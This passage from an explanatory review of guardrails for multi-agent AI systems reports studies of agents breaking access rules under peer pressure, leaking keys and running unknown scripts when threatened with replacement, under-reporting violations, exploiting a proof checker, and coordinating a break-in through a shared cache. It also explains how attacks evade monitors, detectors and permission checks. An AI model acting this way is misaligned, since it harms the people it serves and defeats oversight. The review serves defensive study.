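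Iyer and Babu repeated two of the attacks with six hosted models, including Claude Opus 4.8. With every model, the attack that falsified the contract succeeded in all 24 trials without ContractGuard and in none with it. These models were much newer than those in most of the tests described so far, but they still called the dangerous tool once the gate had revealed it.

### Harm that the rules allow

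The false pressure report got past even the strictest rules because the agent had permission to write reports. Leong found the same weakness in a test with file deletions. In 1,350 trials, agents tried 83 times to delete a file outside their token's permitted area, and no such file was deleted. But in 31 of 42 trials, an agent with a valid token caused deletions inside the permitted area. The check worked as designed in both cases, but it could not determine whether anyone wanted the files in the permitted area deleted.

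An inflated invoice that stays under the payment limit would also pass the permission check, for the same reason. Limiting the number of payments can reduce the total loss, but it doesn't verify that the company owes the money.

A monitor also cannot enforce a rule that its policy lacks. *Agenra* (2026) notes that this limit applies even to the Agenra system, which has a formally verified core and can block every action that violates the installed policy. The paper also describes a policy that requires the monitor to look up an address in a company directory. If an attacker has changed the directory, the monitor follows its rule correctly and approves the wrong address. The list of approved suppliers in the invoice example has the same weakness, so the company needs to protect changes to that list as carefully as it protects the payments.

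Aljumaily and colleagues simulated the effect of missing rules on an agent under the attacker's full control. They rated the worst action in each run from 0 to 10. The average was 0.69 with every task-specific rule in place, 1.62 when each rule had a 20% chance of being missing, and 10 without any rules. The exact values depend on the ratings they chose for each tool.

A company can ask a person to approve actions that it can't judge by rules alone. In another simulation, Aljumaily and colleagues assumed a reviewer who initially catches 90% of harmful requests and becomes less careful with fatigue and repetition. Without fixed rules, an agent that kept asking obtained approval for a severe action in every run. With a reviewer who never tired, this still happened in 92.6% of runs. At an error rate of 10% per request, 22 independent requests would give the agent a 90% chance of at least one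 approval.

Automatically refusing every request after the first one in a run reduced the share of runs with a severe action to 17.3%. The reviewer was more useful when combined with the task-specific rules. When the software sent every risky action to the reviewer after the agent read untrusted content, the attack success rate fell from 23.1% to 8.7%. The reviewer's behaviour in these simulations is an assumption, and no people took part.

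### Actions that no rule covers

A permission check protects only the actions that pass through it, and developers of multi-agent systems can easily leave some out. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, output checks run only for the agent that produces the final answer, and tool checks run only for the tools the developer has attached them to. In the invoice example, the input check would examine the user's request to the supervisor but not the payment order that the supervisor sends to the executor, so the company would have to attach a check to the payment tool itself. If it later gave another agent a second payment tool without a check, that agent could use it to pay anyone.

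In the same software, however, a request for human approval pauses the whole run, even when the tool that needs approval belongs to an agent further down the chain.

Many developers have to add permission checks themselves. Dantuluri and Sundi examined the default settings of three common agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none of them restricts what a hijacked agent or its sub-agents can do. They tested LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two. None of the three claims to provide authorisation. The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, offers partial protection. It limits each access token to one server, but it does not narrow permissions when one agent delegates to another.

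In a simulated test of their own system, a compromised sub-agent that inherited the main agent's credentials could take all 8,100 possible actions. With permissions limited to its task, it could take 1.5 on average. That average depends on how narrowly the simulation defines a task, and some real tasks need far broader permissions.

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* provides similar evidence from practice. It describes six months of attacks by the company's security testers on a range of AI agents. Four failures recurred: people could use an agent without authorisation, its tools could run arbitrary code, nothing limited its network connections, and it could read passwords and keys. Developers had most often tried to prevent harm with instructions in the prompt, sometimes adding a second model as a judge, and the testers routinely got past both. The article doesn't give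 success rates or the number of agents tested, and one of the products it recommends is NVIDIA's own.

The testers also found that lists of permitted commands offer limited protection. Software developers need commands that install packages or run tests, and these can execute whatever code an attacker has supplied. Even an agent without a command tool may be able to run code if it can write to files that other programs execute. A rule for the command tool would not prevent this, so NVIDIA recommends running such agents in an isolated environment and restricting where they can write.

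Limits on network connections made the attacks slower and less reliable, because the testers had to do everything through the agent. They still obtained some passwords and keys by persuading agents to reveal them in ordinary chat replies, which the network rules did not cover. NVIDIA recommends keeping such secrets where the agent can't read them.

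## How the network and the other agents change the result

A guardrail that works well in one group of agents can fail in another. In the invoice example, if the researcher sends a false bank account only to the reviewer, the reviewer sees the claim once. If all four agents read each other's messages, the reviewer may see the same claim again from the supervisor and the executor, which have no other source for it.

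### Who can write to whom

Zhang and colleagues varied the topology, or the pattern of who can send messages to whom, in their study of graph and confidence-based detectors. The agents again ran on Llama-3.1-8B and settled multiple-choice questions by majority vote after several rounds. An attack succeeded if the group chose the wrong answer the attacker wanted.

In the random networks in the table, each possible link exists with a fixed probability, so a higher percentage means more agents receive each other's messages.

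| Topology | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Random, 10% of possible links | 16% |
| Chain | 18% |
| Random, 30% of possible links | 21% |
| Star (one agent in the centre) | 22% |
| Random, 50% of possible links | 28% |
| Random, 70% of possible links | 37% |
| Random, 90% of possible links | 41% |
| Every agent hears every other | 48% |

The attack success rate was three times as high in the densest network as in the sparsest. Honest agents repeat part of what they read, so in a dense network the attacker's claim reaches each agent both directly and through other agents that repeat it.

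The attacker's real effect may have grown even more. Without an attack, agents using the same model got 35% of the questions wrong. If those errors were split evenly among three wrong options, the group would choose the attacker's answer by mistake about 12% of the time. By this rough estimate, the attack added about four percentage points in the sparsest network and 36 in the densest.

The sparse network may have done better partly because some attackers could not reach any other agent. Zhang and colleagues do not state the number of agents, but if there were five, including one attacker, and 10% of the possible links were present, the attacker would have no outgoing link in about 66% of networks (0.9⁴). They also don't report how well the agents in each topology answer questions without an attack, so it is unclear how much useful discussion was lost in the sparse networks.

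The 18% for a chain does not apply to the invoice example, although that system also passes work from one agent to the next. In a vote, the group loses only one vote when an agent is deceived, but the executor acts alone, so a false account number has to get through on only one path to cause a payment.

### Signals that fade from round to round

Zhang and colleagues also measured how long a detector can keep telling attackers apart from honest agents. They compared topologies by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attacker gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen honest agent, with ties counting as half.

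Suppose two attackers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest agents score 0.5 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair an attacker with an honest agent, and the attacker has the higher score in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

The next table shows how the signals changed under the subtle attacks, which keep the attacker's messages close to honest ones. The values also appear to be AUROCs. "Pruning" means that the confidence-based defence blocked uncertain messages before other agents could read them.

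| Round | Vectors, no pruning | Confidence, no pruning | Vectors, with pruning | Confidence, with pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

Without pruning, the vectors identified the attacker no better than chance by the third round, and confidence did only slightly better. Zhang and colleagues explain that honest agents repeat the attacker's claims, so their messages come to resemble the attacker's. The conflicting claims also make honest agents less certain, so low confidence no longer identifies the attacker. Under the obvious attack, both signals stayed at 0.86 or higher.

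An AUROC summarises a detector's performance over all possible thresholds. It can be roughly converted into a bypass rate at a single threshold if the scores of attackers and honest agents follow bell curves of equal width. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of honest agents, a detector with an AUROC of 0.83 would then catch about 38% of attackers, and one with an AUROC of 0.55 would catch about 7%. A tester who measured the confidence signal in round 1 would therefore report a bypass rate of about 62%, but one who measured it in round 3 would report about 93%. With pruning from the start, the round 3 rate would be about 76%.

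Topology affected this decline too. The AUROC first fell below a set threshold in the third round in the chain and the sparsest network, and in the second round in the star. In the three densest networks, it was below the threshold from the first round.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that defenders should act early, but the results for dense networks suggest that even the first round may be too late. Those results are slightly puzzling, since agents write their first answers before reading each other's messages. The round count may start after the first exchange, or the detector may combine the vectors of linked agents, as graph detectors do.

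### Which agents the attacker controls

In *MASTRIKE*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much an attack's success depends on which agents the attacker controls and whether those agents act together. Their systems imitated work in finance, software engineering and customer relations, with safety checks divided among several agents. Only a few agents had much influence on the attack success rate, and these varied from task to task.

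When two compromised agents acted together, attacks succeeded in 51% to 62% of cases on average, depending on the model. Four other methods that also controlled two agents averaged between 0% and 19%. With those methods, controlling more agents sometimes lowered the success rate, because the compromised agents contradicted each other.

Coordination probably does not explain the whole gap. The coordinated attacker also revised failed attacks, which most other methods did not, and Xu and colleagues designed the tasks so that an attacker would need more than one agent.

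The guardrails' accuracy also depended on which agents were compromised. Xu and colleagues ran several of Salesforce's guardrails on recordings of the attacks, and some were twice as accurate for certain groups of compromised agents as for others. A detection rate measured with one group may therefore greatly overstate the rate for another.

Ten agents form 45 pairs. If an attack works through only one pair, a tester who picks a pair at random has about a 2% chance of finding it. In the invoice example, the researcher and the reviewer are an obvious pair to test, because the company relies on the reviewer to catch the researcher's errors.

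An agent's rank may also affect the result. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* describes a study that cast language models as bosses and subordinates. The subordinates were easier to persuade and tended to comply when a boss asked for something unsafe. If this holds for the invoice system, a test with a compromised researcher agent would underestimate the danger of a compromised supervisor agent.

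### Teammates who change course

Other agents can influence an agent's decision without giving it any instructions. In *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, Laurmaa, a research engineer at the security company Check Point, reports an experiment by the company. The tested agent worked in a simulated finance team and needed a file to finish a report, but its instructions prohibited it from opening the folder that contained the file. To follow the rule, it had to say that it was stuck and ask for help.

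Before each step, the agent read a shared board with updates from ten teammates. Check Point scripted all the teammates' messages, so only the tested agent used a language model. This let the researchers repeat each condition hundreds of times and change one thing at a time.

In some runs, the teammates argued for breaking the rule. In others, they agreed to follow it but later reported that they had opened the folder. They did not explain why or ask the agent to do the same. The main experiment had its own baseline, so its results can be compared only with each other.

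| Series | What the teammates did | Agent opened the folder |
|---|---|---|
| First series | No argument or reversal | 33% |
| First series | Argued from costs and benefits | 9% |
| First series | Insisted that the rule no longer applied | 11% |
| First series | Appealed to a past favour | 17% |
| First series | One teammate reversed | 48% |
| Main experiment | No reversals | 44% |
| Main experiment | Four teammates reversed | 74% |
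| Main experiment | Eight teammates reversed | 98% |

A filter that reads messages one at a time would be most likely to block the open arguments, which made the agent more careful. It could miss the harmful reports, which contained no instructions and looked like ordinary updates. A graph detector that looks for outliers could also fail, because when eight of ten teammates have stopped following the rule, it may flag the two that still follow it. A permission check on the folder would have worked in every condition.

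Laurmaa suggests that a reversal after initial agreement looks like a sign of new information, while an open argument is easier to recognise as pressure. But the two kinds of message also differed in that only the arguments asked the agent to do something, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

The 98% comes from one unnamed model in a scenario that Check Point had adjusted so that the agent would break the rule about half the time. An undecided agent is easier to sway than one that almost always obeys. Eight reversals multiplied the agent's odds of breaking the rule by about 62. If reversals had the same effect on an agent that normally breaks the rule in 1% of runs, eight would raise its rate to about 39%, and four to only 3.5%. The experiment doesn't confirm that the effect would be the same for such an agent, but the calculation shows how strongly the result depends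 on how often the agent already breaks the rule.

In more than 400 violations after at least one reversal, the agent never mentioned a teammate as a reason, and in about 90% of them it gave no explanation at all. To trace a teammate's influence, investigators would need a record of every message the agent had received before it acted. Check Point, which sells software that controls agents' actions, also recommends enforcing access rules outside the model.

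### Other forms of group pressure

A test by AE Studio suggests that models differ greatly in how they respond to a group. According to TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts*, nine coding agents had to repair a pricing service while keeping a key secret. A forum of 24 other agents had the solution, but required the coding agents to share the key and run an unknown script in return.

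Across 181 trials, the agents gave away the key in 15% and ran the script in 24%. On ordinary forums, the figures were 2% and 0%. GPT-6.1 Sol refused every request in 50 trials, which by the rule of three puts the upper limit on its compliance rate at about 6%. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 accounted for much of the leaked material. An average over several models can therefore hide both a model that resists well and one that rarely resists.

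Telling the agents that failure would lead to their replacement also raised the share that ran the script from 19% to 34%. The agents reported only eight of the 43 handovers of the key without being asked, but admitted all 43 when the researchers asked. Asking an agent what it did may therefore work better than waiting for it to report a violation, though the Check Point results suggest that its explanation of why it did it is less useful.

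The Korean newspaper article *승인은 나중에 받자” 부추기자…AI 에이전트, 기밀정보 무단 공개* (송, 2026) describes a larger study, in which researchers from New York University Abu Dhabi, McGill University and elsewhere gave six models 3,360 tasks in 16 simulated workplaces. They varied three influences: advice from a peer agent to skip a safety procedure, memories of past exceptions, and an order from a superior to act before getting approval.

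Agents disclosed confidential information without permission in 16.5% of cases with none of these influences, 60.1% with a combination of two, and 50.3% with all three. Testers who try only the setting with the most pressure may therefore miss the one with the most disclosures. The lower rate with all three may also fit Check Point's finding that open arguments can make an agent more careful, but the combined figures don't show which influence was responsible.

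### A live platform with more than 100 agents

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. Unlike scripted teammates, these agents could react to what the tested agent did. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5. A timer activated each agent every few minutes, and the agent could then post in a forum, send direct messages, trade goods or make payments. By the time of the tests, the agents had weeks of conversation history.

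The platform had basic guardrails. Agents voted on each other's posts, and those with low scores lost access to some tools. They also had to wait 30 minutes between posts and could use their tools only a limited number of times.

In one attack, a single message spread through all six agents in a test group. Each agent disclosed private data and then passed the message to another. It circulated for more than 12 minutes, causing over 100 model calls, until the agents reached the limits on their actions.

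The six disclosures were steps in one chain that came from one message, so six out of six doesn't establish a success rate of 100%. Even if each agent had decided independently, a fairly weak attack with an acceptance rate of 61% per agent would produce six acceptances in a row about 5% of the time.

A simple calculation shows why the same guardrail can stop an attack from spreading in one network but not in another. If every deceived agent passes the message to k others, and each of them accepts it with probability q, then one deceived agent leads to

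k × q

newly deceived agents on average. The attack tends to grow when this number is above 1 and to die out when it is below 1. Suppose a filter halves q from 0.6 to 0.3. If each agent writes to two others, the number falls from 1.2 to 0.6, and the attack dies out. If each agent writes to ten others, it falls from 6 to 3, and the attack still spreads quickly at first. (The formula ignores agents that receive the message twice, so it works only in the early stages.) Limits on how many messages an agent can send reduce k without having to recognise the attack.

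In the second failure, the attacker persuaded one trusted agent to post a false accusation about another. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that had posted it, and some comments included invented evidence for the accusation. An agent that objected received more downvotes than upvotes. The voting system, which was supposed to restrain harmful agents, made the accusation look more credible.

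In the third attack, the attacker registered three accounts that vouched for each other. Many of the agents they contacted disclosed information after what seemed to be a careful check, while others refused to accept agreement between accounts as proof. This weakness affects any guardrail that asks several agents to confirm a claim. Three independent agents that each wrongly confirm a false claim 10% of the time will all confirm it in 0.1% of cases, but an attacker who controls all three can have them confirm it every time.

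In the fourth failure, the attacker asked one agent to collect information from another, and the first agent rewrote the request in its own words. The target saw only a message from a peer and disclosed sensitive personal data over five messages. Microsoft Research notes that nobody could recognise this pattern from a single agent's point of view, so the platform's operator would have to trace messages across the network.

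Microsoft Research's examples of these failures show that the attacks are possible on a platform with these guardrails, but it gives no overall success rates. A separate Microsoft report, *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, is based on a year of tests and describes compromised agents that claim a false identity or excessive permissions when they report to a coordinating agent. It warns that tests of the model alone will not reveal this problem, which is another reason to test whole systems.

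The network also became more resistant over time. After the attacks led to a discussion on the forum, one agent wrote a text about protecting privacy that became a top post. Other agents later used similar language when they refused attacks that had worked before. No developer had specifically instructed the agents to do this.

Agents that learn to resist attacks help the platform, but they make test results harder to compare. If testers try a second guardrail after the agents have learned from attacks on the first, the second may look better than it is. In Han's tests of source labels, however, records of successful attacks made later attacks more likely to work. Testers therefore need to restore the agents' memories and shared posts to the same state before each test, or at least report the order of the tests.

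### Messages that the guardrail never receives

Agents can also influence each other through shared files and libraries. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems. Their instructions prohibited cheating, but one agent found a weakness in the program that checked their proofs.

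The system added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents could learn the method. Some agents also passed it on in direct messages, but a guardrail that monitored only those messages would have missed the copies in the library. The checker's mistake was especially harmful because approval put the false proofs where all the agents could find them. As on Microsoft's platform, some agents resisted by examining suspicious proofs, warning others and suggesting fixes.

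When a company maps who can influence whom, it should include any file, library or other storage that one agent can write to and another can read. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing used a shared software cache as a message board and, as Laurmaa recounts, coordinated their break-in at Hugging Face there. Guardrails on the intended channels would not have detected those messages.
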